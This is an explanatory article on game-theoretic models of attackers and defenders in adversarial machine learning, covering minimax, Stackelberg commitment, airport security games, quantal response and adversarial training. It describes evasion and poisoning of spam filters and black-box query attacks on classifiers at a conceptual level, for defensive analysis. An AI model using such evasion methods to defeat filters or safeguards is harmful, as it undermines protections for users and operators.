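# Attacker-defender games in adversarial machine learning: their equilibria, and whether attackers have a structural advantage

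## What is an attacker-defender game, and what would count as an attacker advantage?

An attacker-defender game is a mathematical model in which one party protects a system, another tries to get past the protection, and each party's outcome depends on what both do. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of learned systems under deliberate attack, use these games to analyse spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and the safeguards around language models.

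A mail provider trains a spam filter on old messages and deploys it. A spammer opens an account with the same provider, mails himself an advertisement and finds it in the junk folder. He swaps a common spam word for a rarer synonym, then alters the header, and keeps testing changes until the message reaches the inbox. He then sends that version to everyone else. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call him the "shifty spammer" and give two practical conditions for his success. He needs some way of seeing whether a message got through, and his changes must not spoil the advertisement, since a heavily disguised sales pitch may sell less. Spammers often do have this feedback. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes how they refine their methods by watching which messages pass.

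The spammer's win in this round doesn't show that attackers have an advantage in general. He might have won because he moved last, because no filter could have stopped him, because each attempt cost him almost nothing, or simply because this provider built a bad filter. We need a little game theory to tell these explanations apart.

### The basic terms

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how well each player does under each combination of strategies. Suppose the spammer has two versions of his advertisement, one with the pitch in the text and one with it behind a link. The provider has enough computing time to check each message for suspicious text or suspicious links, but not both. The provider loses 1 when an advertisement gets through and 0 when the filter stops it.

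| Provider's loss | Spammer sends text pitch | Spammer sends link pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Provider inspects text | 0 | 1 |
| Provider inspects links | 1 | 0 |

Inspecting text every time is a pure strategy, a single definite choice. Tossing a coin for each message is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the choices. The game is zero-sum if the spammer gains exactly what the provider loses, and general-sum otherwise. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. If the provider always inspects text, the spammer's best response is to send the link.

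A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. No pair of pure strategies in the table is an equilibrium, because in every cell one side would do better by switching. The equilibrium is for the provider and the spammer each to choose between their two options at random with equal probability. Half the advertisements then get through on average, and neither side can improve on that alone. One half is also the value of this game, which is the expected loss that the provider can guarantee not to exceed and that the spammer can guarantee to cause.

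The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't specify who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and best-responds. Heinrich von Stackelberg devised the model for two firms selling the same product. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes one firm announcing how much it will sell and the other deciding after hearing this. In security applications the defender leads. For instance, police commit to a patrol schedule, and an attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) includes a version of this game for computer networks, and *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) includes one for neural networks.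 The spam case is similar, since the filter is already running when the spammer starts to test it. Leading is not obviously a disadvantage, because, as Bošanský and colleagues point out, a leader can always commit to its Nash strategy and can often do better.

Real contests may not be zero-sum. Barreno and colleagues assume for ease of exposition that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, but *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) warns against taking this for granted. A defender may want as many correct answers as possible, while the attacker gains only from particular mistakes. For example, an intruder at a secure building gains nothing if the face-recognition system mistakes him for someone else without access. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016), the attacker collects a reward, minus a penalty if the filter detects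 him. The defender also loses from false alarms, such as legitimate email sent to the junk folder, which don't benefit the attacker.

### When the defender is a learned model

In machine learning, the defender's strategy is usually a classifier, a function that assigns each input to a class. Dritsoula and colleagues write a filter as c: V → {0, 1}, where V is the set of all possible inputs, described by the features the filter measures, and 1 means "attack".

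The spammer who rewrites his message is practising evasion, which means altering the input at test time, after training, without changing the filter. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Barreno and colleagues imagine a filter that retrains periodically on new mail and looks only at which words a message contains. A spammer who plans to sell watches first sends harmless-looking messages that use the same words as his pitch in a different order. Once the filter has learned to associate those words with ordinary mail, he sends the pitch. In both games, the defender moves first by choosing a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses how to generate the test inputs and, in poisoning, some of the training data.

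An attacker who may do anything wins trivially, so the rules have to limit him. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts these limits into a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For images, researchers usually express the capabilities as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. If x is the original input and D measures distance, the attacker may submit any x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. An adversarial example is an input altered within such limits so that the model gets it wrong. A classifier's adversarial risk is its expected error when the attacker replaces each input with the worst one the budget allows.

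The budget makes the problem precise, but spammers don't keep to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be imperceptible and found no compelling case. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it still carries the advertisement. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is highly limited. They defend it because a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, but they accept that a classifier that withstands changes within ε may still fail against attackers who exceed it.

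The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, though he may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The spammer with a test account is a black-box attacker with query access. Without queries, he could still train a stand-in model on similar data, craft inputs that beat it, and try those inputs on the real target, an attack described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018).

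Not knowing a model's internals is a modest obstacle for an attacker. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques can evade classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure doesn't account for a provider who is watching for test messages, and Barreno and colleagues note that a spammer who tries too many variants risks being noticed because there are so many.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

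Security analysts standardly assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so security has to rest on the key, which the owner can replace. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes a translation in which he says a good system could be "stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) cites a shorter version by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, "the enemy knows the system".

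Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, saying that anyone who evaluates a defence should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. For example, the defender may draw fresh randomness for each input, provided the probabilities are public. Adding the same secret random vector to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing the output he sees with the output he expected. In a mixed strategy, the result of each random draw is an acceptable secret. A spammer may know that the provider inspects links half the time, but not whether it will inspect the links in his message.

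An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and Carlini and colleagues consider tests against anything weaker to be of very limited use. This standard is meant for judging defences and poorly describes the average spammer, who may know almost nothing about the filter. Hiding the filter's design makes his attack harder. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) acknowledges this but adds that an adaptive attacker can get round the secrecy. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) interprets Kerckhoffs as warning against secrecy as the main protection, which leaves room for it as one measure among many.

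Park and Park go further and argue that secrecy can backfire. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine for flaws, and a closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious hackers exploit them and tend to expect a larger reward. Malicious hackers are therefore more willing to make the extra effort, so they make up a larger share of those who examine the closed system. In equilibrium, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in the closed system than in the open one. The proof requires a sufficiently large number of hackers, including some well-meaning ones who can examine open systems without effort, so it does not directly cover the case where everyone must make some effort. It also assumes that a flaw can be repaired once reported, which may not be true of many errors of a learned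 classifier. The result is therefore weaker support for publishing a spam filter than for publishing an operating system.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, analysts assume that the attacker knows the defence. This makes the defender a Stackelberg leader, meaning that the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

### Four meanings of "attacker advantage"

"Attacker advantage" may mean a second-mover advantage, where the defender does worse because the attacker moves second. Its size is the duality gap, the difference between the defender's loss when the attacker moves second and when the attacker moves first. With pure strategies in the table above, the gap is 1, the largest possible, because a provider who commits to inspecting text loses 1, while one who already knows which version is coming loses 0. Gilmer and colleagues explain how this advantage arises for learned models. Any attack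 procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Once the attack depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

Or the game may have a high value to the attacker, so that the defender does badly whoever moves first. If the spammer could hide his pitch in any of ten equally good places and the provider could inspect only one per message, the provider could do no better than to choose the place at random, and nine in ten advertisements would still get through.

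A third claim is that the attacker has a cost advantage, meaning that attacking takes less money and effort than defending. For example, Gilmer and colleagues note that subtly altering a road sign to fool a self-driving car takes expertise, while knocking the sign over takes none. The balance can also favour the defender. Operators of statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker could fool the detectors, and use them where attackers have little economic reason to try.

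The last and simplest claim is that attacks often succeed in practice. Researchers measure this by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or attacked test cases, depending on the study, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Tests of filters often report a related measure, accuracy. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter fell from 96.83% on a test set with the original phishing emails to as low as 88.00% after language models rephrased them. Accuracy also counts legitimate mail, so it is not an attack success rate, but the drop shows that rewording can make a filter in daily use less accurate. It does not show whether a better filter would have resisted the rewording, or what resources the rewording required.

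An attacker can succeed often without a second-mover advantage. Suppose a fraudster's opening message is a polite question about a bicycle for sale, worded exactly as an honest stranger would write it. The provider cannot block the message without also blocking honest strangers, and it cares more about them than about the fraud, so the message always passes. It would still pass if the fraudster had to show it to the provider before the provider chose a filter. The order of moves makes no difference, so the duality gap is zero even though the game has a high value for the fraudster.

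An attacker can also have a second-mover advantage without a cost advantage. Suppose the provider who must pick one pure strategy spends $100 setting up the rule. The spammer spends six times as much, $600, on test accounts and rewriting before he learns that the filter ignores links, and the campaign then earns him $1,000. If he had to choose his version first, the provider would pick the other rule and stop him.

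## Does the defender lose by having to commit first?

In a zero-sum game where the defender must use a pure strategy, committing first never helps the defender and often hurts. For example, a mail provider that must choose between inspecting text and inspecting links loses every time if the spammer can find out which it chose. This disadvantage disappears if the defender can randomise, and in games that are not zero-sum, the defender can even gain by committing first.

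### Zero-sum games

Write L(d, a) for the defender's loss when the defender plays d and the attacker plays a. A defender who moves first expects the attacker to pick the most damaging a, and so chooses the d whose worst case is mildest. The resulting loss is min_d max_a L(d, a). If the attacker has to move first, the defender sees a and picks the best reply, and the loss is max_a min_d L(d, a). In every game,

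max_a min_d L(d, a) ≤ min_d max_a L(d, a).

To see why, take any pair d′ and a′. The smallest loss the defender could suffer against a′ is at most L(d′, a′), which is at most the largest loss the attacker could inflict on d′. This is true of every pair, including the best a′ for the attacker and the best d′ for the defender. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the duality gap.

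In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the gap closes when both players may use mixed strategies. His minimax theorem covers zero-sum games between two players who each have finitely many pure strategies. If x and y are mixed strategies and L(x, y) is the expected loss, then

max_y min_x L(x, y) = min_x max_y L(x, y),

and this common number is the value of the game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the point with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Announcing that you will play Rock is a bad idea, but announcing that you will choose each option with probability one third costs you nothing.

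Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker will strike one of them, and the defender loses that target's value unless the guard is there.

| Defender's loss | Attack on first target | Attack on second target |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at first target | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at second target | 3 | 0 |

If the guard always stands in the same place and the attacker knows it, the defender does best to put the guard at the first target. The attacker then chooses the second, and the defender loses 1. If the attacker had to announce a target first, the guard would go there and the defender would lose nothing, so the duality gap for pure strategies is 1.

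Now suppose the guard stands at the first target with probability p. The defender loses 3(1 − p) on average if the attacker strikes the first target, and p if he strikes the second. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4. Either attack then causes an average loss of 0.75, and the attacker cannot do better even if he knows p. He can also guarantee an average of 0.75 by striking the first target with probability 1/4, because the defender then loses that much wherever the guard stands. So 0.75 is the value of the game, and the defender's average loss is the same whether she announces p in advance or chooses at the same time as the attacker.

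If the attacker can see where the guard is before he strikes, the defender's average loss rises to 1.5, twice the value of the game. Three times in four, the attacker finds the guard at the first target and takes the second, so the defender loses 1. One time in four, he finds the guard at the second target and takes the first, so the defender loses 3. The defender would do better to keep the guard at the first target all the time, which limits the loss to 1.

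The defender commits first to the same mixture in both versions. The only difference is whether the attacker can predict the draw, so the harm comes from predictability, not from moving first. As with the spam filter, the defender can publish the probabilities but must keep the draws secret. The draws also must not follow an obvious pattern, since an attacker who spots it knows where the guard will be even if the overall frequencies are right. A classifier can randomise too, but whether that helps depends on what the attacker can see and how often he can try.

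### When commitment helps

In a zero-sum game, a defender can at best lose nothing by committing first. Most security problems are not zero-sum, and in those the defender may be able to influence what the attacker wants to do. Conitzer shows this with a small abstract game, whose payoffs also fit a city that inspects restaurants. The first number in each cell is the city's payoff and the second is the restaurant's. Both players now want high numbers.

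| City, restaurant | Restaurant cuts corners | Restaurant keeps clean |
|---|---|---|
| City does not inspect | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| City inspects | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

An inspection lowers the city's payoff by 1 whatever the restaurant does, and a clean kitchen raises it by 2. The restaurant prefers to cut corners if no inspector is coming, and to be clean and get a good certificate if one is.

When the city and the restaurant choose simultaneously, the city never inspects, because not inspecting is better for it in both columns. The restaurant expects this and cuts corners, so the city gets 1. If the city can bind itself to inspect every time, the restaurant keeps clean and the city gets 2. An announcement alone would not work, because once the restaurant had cleaned its kitchen, the city would save 1 by not inspecting, and the restaurant would anticipate that.

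The city can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it commits to inspecting with probability 0.51. The restaurant then expects 0.51 from keeping clean and 0.49 from cutting corners, so it keeps clean, and the city's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the inspection probability falls towards one half, the city's payoff rises towards 2.5.

As with the guard, this works only if the restaurant cannot see the result of the draw. If the city tossed a coin and announced whether the inspector was coming, the restaurant would keep clean only when there was an inspection. The city would get 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5, which is less than it gets by always inspecting.

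A general result explains why the best commitment here is a mixture. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in games without certain coincidental ties, if the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, then that strategy and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the leader would gain by switching to another strategy while the follower's reply stayed the same. The leader could then do slightly better by committing to play that other strategy with a probability too small to change the reply, so the pure commitment could not have been the best one. So in these games, a leader whose best commitment beats every Nash equilibrium must be randomising.

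### Why leading is at least as good as moving simultaneously

The city's gain is an instance of a theorem from *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010). In a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gets at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

A correlated equilibrium involves a mediator, who draws a pair of strategies, one for each player, from a probability distribution that both players know, and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws the two strategies independently.

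If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can do at least as well by committing first as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the follower can infer from each recommendation how likely the leader is to be playing each strategy, and obeying the recommendation is a best response to that mixture. The leader's overall payoff is an average across the possible recommendations, so at least one of them comes with a mixture that gives the leader the average or better. If the leader commits to that mixture, the recommended reply is still a best response, so the leader gets at least the average payoff.

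Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, give another proof that shows more clearly where the advantage comes from. In a correlated equilibrium, both players must be willing to follow their instructions. A committed leader doesn't have to be willing, because it can no longer deviate. The leader therefore maximises the same payoff under fewer constraints, and removing a constraint cannot lower a maximum. In the restaurant game, the constraint removed is that the city must not prefer to cancel the inspection.

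Without the assumption about ties, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere in an interval. Von Stengel and Zamir's earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), shows that this interval is still at least as good as the set of the leader's Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs, and that it is a single number in games without coincidental ties.

The theorem has two limits that matter for security. First, it compares leading only with moving simultaneously, not with following. In a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, all three give the defender the value of the game, but in other games a defender might still prefer to see the attacker's strategy first. Second, it covers only two players. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more, so a provider whose attackers compete with or learn from one another cannot rely on the theorem.

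### Computing the best commitment

A leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, and trying a fine grid of them quickly becomes impractical. With ten pure strategies and probabilities in whole percentage points, there are more than four trillion mixtures. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method that considers the follower's possible replies one at a time. Conitzer explains the method in his later paper.

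Pick one reply, t\*, and find the best mixture for the leader among those to which t\* is a best response. Let p(s) be the probability that the leader plays the pure strategy s, and let u_L and u_F be the payoffs of the leader and the follower. The problem is to

maximise Σ_s p(s) u_L(s, t\*)

subject to Σ_s p(s) [u_F(s, t\*) − u_F(s, t)] ≥ 0 for every reply t,

with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear, and computers can solve very large ones. The leader solves one for each reply and uses the mixture with the highest payoff. Some replies may never be a best response to anything, in which case their programs have no solution and the leader ignores them.

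The restaurant has two replies, so the city needs to solve two programs. Let p now be the probability of an inspection. The restaurant is willing to keep clean only if p is at least 1/2. If it does, the city gets 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2.5. The restaurant is willing to cut corners only if p is at most 1/2. If it does, the city gets 1 − p, which is highest at p = 0, where it equals 1. Since 2.5 is more than 1, the city inspects half the time.

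This method runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, so in this respect the leader's problem is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding such an equilibrium, and the complexity results that Conitzer reviews suggest that there may not be one.

The best commitment is easy to find only if the payoff table is small and the leader knows its entries. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011) that the number of ways to assign guards to targets grows exponentially, so the table for a real security problem may be too large to write down. The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs, whereas the follower only needs to see the leader's mixture. A defender that is unsure which of several kinds of attacker it faces can assign each a probability, but finding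 the best commitment is then NP-hard, meaning that researchers do not expect any fast method to work in every case.

### Who decides a tie

When the city inspects exactly half the time, the restaurant is indifferent between keeping clean and cutting corners. The city gets 2.5 if the restaurant keeps clean, as assumed in the calculation, but only 0.5 if it cuts corners.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its best commitment assuming that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower does what is worst for the leader. The weak version seems more suitable for security, but under it the leader may have no best commitment. The city, for example, can get 2.49 or 2.499 by inspecting slightly more than half the time, and it gets a little more the closer it moves to one half, but at exactly one half its payoff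 collapses. *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers* credits von Stengel and Zamir with observing that, in general, the leader's payoff may approach a limit without attaining it. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, note that efficient methods exist for both versions when there is one follower.

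Most work on security uses the strong version, usually on the grounds that assuming favourable tie-breaking is harmless. The city can inspect 50.1% of the time, which makes the restaurant strictly prefer to stay clean, at almost no loss to the city.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, object that this small adjustment may be impossible when there are limits on how the defender can assign its resources. For example, suppose a single checkpoint protects the road to two airport terminals, and the police can staff it half the time. An attacker who gets past it values the terminals equally, but the airport would lose 10 at the first and 2 at the second. In the strong equilibrium, the attacker chooses the second terminal, and the expected loss is 1. But staffing the checkpoint slightly more or less often changes the appeal of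 both terminals by the same amount, so the attacker stays indifferent and the police cannot steer him to the second. If he chooses the first, the expected loss is 5.

Guo and colleagues propose an alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which always exists and gives the defender the highest payoff it can guarantee. Their objection shows that the strong equilibrium can overstate the value of commitment, but not that the defender would be better off without committing.

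This problem does not arise in a zero-sum game. In the first example, the attacker is indifferent between the two targets when the guard uses the 3/4 mixture, but the defender loses 0.75 however the attacker breaks the tie.

### When the attacker may not be watching

A defender who commits to a mixed strategy usually hopes to influence an attacker who is watching. But the attacker may not be watching, because surveillance costs money and some measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. If so, the game is effectively simultaneous, and a strategy that would work well against an observant attacker may be a poor choice.

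Korzhyk and colleagues studied when the defender need not worry about this. In their security games, the defender assigns resources, such as guards, to targets, and the attacker strikes one target. Guarding a target always makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the defender's gain can differ from the attacker's loss, so the game need not be zero-sum. Each resource covers a schedule, a set of targets that it protects together. An air marshal's schedule might be an outbound flight and the return flight.

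Their main condition is that every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so that a resource able to protect two targets may also protect just one of them. Then every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so it is a sensible choice whether or not the attacker observes it. The Nash equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. Any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, so the two sides don't need to coordinate on the same equilibrium.

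In their proof, Korzhyk and colleagues first show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff, as they would be if the game were zero-sum. They then suppose that some Stackelberg strategy leaves the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could instead take a strategy that achieves the minimum and reduce its coverage of the attacker's favourite targets until they were all slightly more attractive than the rest. Those targets would still have more protection than under the Stackelberg strategy, and the attacker would still choose among them, so the defender would be better off. This contradicts the assumption that the Stackelberg strategy was the best commitment. The condition on schedules lets the defender reduce coverage of one target without affecting the others.

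Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. One guard must cover either the first two of four targets or the last two.

| Payoff if guarded / if unguarded | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1. Guarding the first pair reduces the attacker's payoff from target 1 faster than his payoff from target 2, so too much protection drives him to target 2. The best commitment is to guard the first pair half the time and spend the other half on targets that the attacker will never strike. He is then indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and if he chooses target 1, the defender gets 9.5. In simultaneous play, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so it guards the first pair all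 the time. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. The defender does much better by committing here, but the commitment only makes sense if the attacker sees it.

Air marshals face this kind of constraint because they have to complete their tours. A marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but this would help only if the attacker believed the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking.

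Even when the condition on schedules holds, the equivalence can also fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of their examples, the defender has one guard and the attacker makes two simultaneous attacks on three targets. If the attacker strikes the first target, the defender gets −11 if it is unguarded and −10 if it is guarded, so the guard hardly reduces the damage. For each of the other two targets, the defender gets −3 if it is struck unguarded and 0 if it is struck guarded. The attacker gets 3 from the first target if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and from each of the others he gets 2 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded.

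In simultaneous play, the defender takes the attack on the first target as given and divides the guard's time equally between the other two, where it can do more good. The attacker strikes the first target and one of the others, and the defender's expected payoff is −12.5. If the attacker can see the defender's strategy, the defender will instead guard the first target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to make the attacker strike the other two, and the expected payoff rises to −5. With a single attack, one strategy could both deter an attack on a target and limit the damage from attacks that will happen anyway, but here the defender has to choose between the two.

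In this game, it is much safer for the defender to assume that the attacker is watching. If the defender plays the Stackelberg strategy and the attacker, without watching, plays his simultaneous equilibrium strategy, the defender gets about −12.8, a third of a point worse than the −12.5 it could have had. If the defender plays the simultaneous strategy against an attacker who is watching, it gets −12.5 instead of the −5 it could have had. Other payoffs could reverse this.

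To find out how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each combination of settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games even when the condition on schedules did not hold, and the share fell to zero as the defender was given more schedules to choose from. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed in many games across a wide range of settings. A spam campaign that sends several versions of a message at once is probably closer to the games with multiple attacks, so a provider cannot assume that the airport results apply to it.

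### The Los Angeles airport deployment

The best-known use of this theory is at Los Angeles International Airport. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the airport has used a program called ARMOR since 2007. The police can set up checkpoints on the roads leading to the terminals and patrol inside with bomb-sniffing dogs, but they don't have enough of either to cover everything all the time. ARMOR therefore treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game and computes a randomised schedule.

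The airport satisfies the condition on schedules, because each checkpoint or dog team covers one target and all units of a kind are interchangeable. In this setting the defender usually has only one equilibrium strategy, and there is a formula for it. Let U be the attacker's payoff from a target when it is unguarded and C his payoff when it is guarded, and let E be the lowest level to which the defender can reduce his best payoff. The defender should guard each target with probability

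(U − E) / (U − C)

if U is at least E, and should leave the remaining targets alone. The strategy is unique as long as no target would give the attacker exactly E while guarded. Every target worth guarding then gives the attacker the same expected payoff. For the guard with targets worth 3 and 1, E is 0.75 and C is 0, and the formula gives 3/4 and 1/4, as before.

So the police at Los Angeles can use the same schedule whether or not attackers are watching. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, in particular that the attacker strikes one target and that the police have a good estimate of what each target is worth to him.

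Korzhyk and colleagues describe the schedule's deployment but do not measure its effect on attacks. They support the approach with theorems and randomly generated games. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that a period without one would prove little, and the police do not see the attackers who look at the airport and decide to go elsewhere. The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a similar program, IRIS, and by 2011 the Transportation Security Administration was testing another for possible use at more than 400 airports. Adoption on that scale is evidence that security agencies found randomised schedules practical, but it does not show that the schedules deterred anyone.

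### Attackers who make mistakes

All of these results assume that the attacker works out his best reply exactly. Real attackers misjudge payoffs, and a common way to model this is quantal response, in which better options are more likely but not certain. If U_j is the attacker's expected payoff from target j, he chooses it with probability

exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k).

The parameter λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 he picks at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always picking the best option. A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium is the defender's best commitment against such an attacker. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) shows that this equilibrium always exists without a tie-breaking rule, because the formula already gives tied options equal probability.

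This matters because the best commitment against a perfect attacker often leaves the attacker indifferent between options. In the restaurant game, the city inspects half the time and expects a payoff of 2.5. But a quantal restaurant that is indifferent keeps clean only half the time, however large λ is, so the city gets 1.5. The defender therefore needs a safety margin, which shrinks as the follower becomes more precise. If λ is 10, the city's best commitment is to inspect about 68% of the time, which gives it about 2.27. If λ is 100, it can inspect 53% of the time and get about 2.47.

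Rahman and colleagues prove that the defender's payoff from the best commitment of this kind approaches the strong Stackelberg payoff as λ grows, provided the defender can get arbitrarily close to that payoff with commitments to which the attacker has only one best reply. Guo and colleagues say this same condition may fail when there are constraints on resources.

Rahman and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated network of 16 computers, in which the defender places decoys and the attacker chooses a machine to attack. They took the vulnerabilities from a public database and valued the machines using a standard severity score, which has two versions in use. Several machines were copies of one another, so ties were common. With the newer scores, the strong Stackelberg calculation predicted a payoff of −76.92 for the defender, but the same strategy earned between −77.41 and −77.45 against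 quantal attackers. Commitments that allowed for mistakes did better for all 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. The shortfall was much larger with the older scores, for which the calculation predicted about −63 and the strategy earned about −80.

The paper's headline gain of 46% to 175% is hard to reconcile with its detailed results for the newer scores, where the average gain was 0.19 points on a payoff of about −77, or about 0.25%. The larger percentages come from separate tests in which Rahman and colleagues varied the costs and rewards and recalculated the payoffs each time. The direction of the effect is well supported within the simulation, but its size depends heavily on how much the tied options differ for the defender.

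The advantage also doesn't require the attacker to follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues tested one fixed commitment, designed for λ = 2, against 18 simulated attackers with various decision rules. It did better than the strong Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, about as well against two and slightly worse against four. Those four concentrated on a single best target, as the strong Stackelberg strategy assumes. The tests included no human attackers, but Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human subjects that support quantal response, and a patrol-scheduling system called PROTECT that has used it in the field.

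A less precise attacker can leave the defender worse off. On a smaller network with eight machines, the defender's best commitment earned −48.94 against a perfect attacker and −51.19 against a quantal attacker with λ = 0.5. When a game is not zero-sum, a defender gains from commitment partly by steering the attacker towards less harmful targets, and an attacker who makes mistakes is harder to steer. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes cannot hurt the defender in this way. For example, the guard who stands at the first target three quarters of the time loses 0.75 on average whichever target the attacker chooses, as long as the attacker cannot see the draw.

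## What is the equilibrium when the defender is a classifier?

The guard in the previous section chose between two targets, whereas a defender who trains a neural network chooses often millions of parameter values, and the attacker chooses a change for every input the network might receive. This game still has a value if both sides can randomise, so the defender loses nothing by committing first as long as the attacker can't see the defender's random draws. Researchers have disagreed about whether the defender needs to randomise. A defender who can choose from a rich enough set of classifiers doesn't need to when there are two classes, but randomising sometimes helps when there are three or more.

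### Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Let θ be the parameters of a classifier, and let ℓ(θ; x, y) be its loss on an input x whose true label is y. The simplest choice is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, define the adversarial risk as

R(θ) = E_(x,y) [ sup_{x′: D(x, x′) ≤ ε} ℓ(θ; x′, y) ].

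The supremum is the worst loss that the attacker can cause, or get arbitrarily close to, by moving x a distance of at most ε. The expectation averages this loss over the distribution of inputs and labels. The supremum is inside the expectation because the attacker picks a separate change for each input. With the 0/1 loss, R(θ) is the share of inputs that the attacker can cause to be misclassified, including those the classifier would get wrong without an attack. If ε is 0, this share is the ordinary error rate.

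Adversarial training looks for the θ with the lowest adversarial risk. This is the defender's problem in a zero-sum Stackelberg game, since the defender fixes θ and the attacker then finds the worst change to each input. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this formulation to two 2018 papers, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban and by Madry and colleagues. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of examples and adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input in small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the input to the nearest permitted point.

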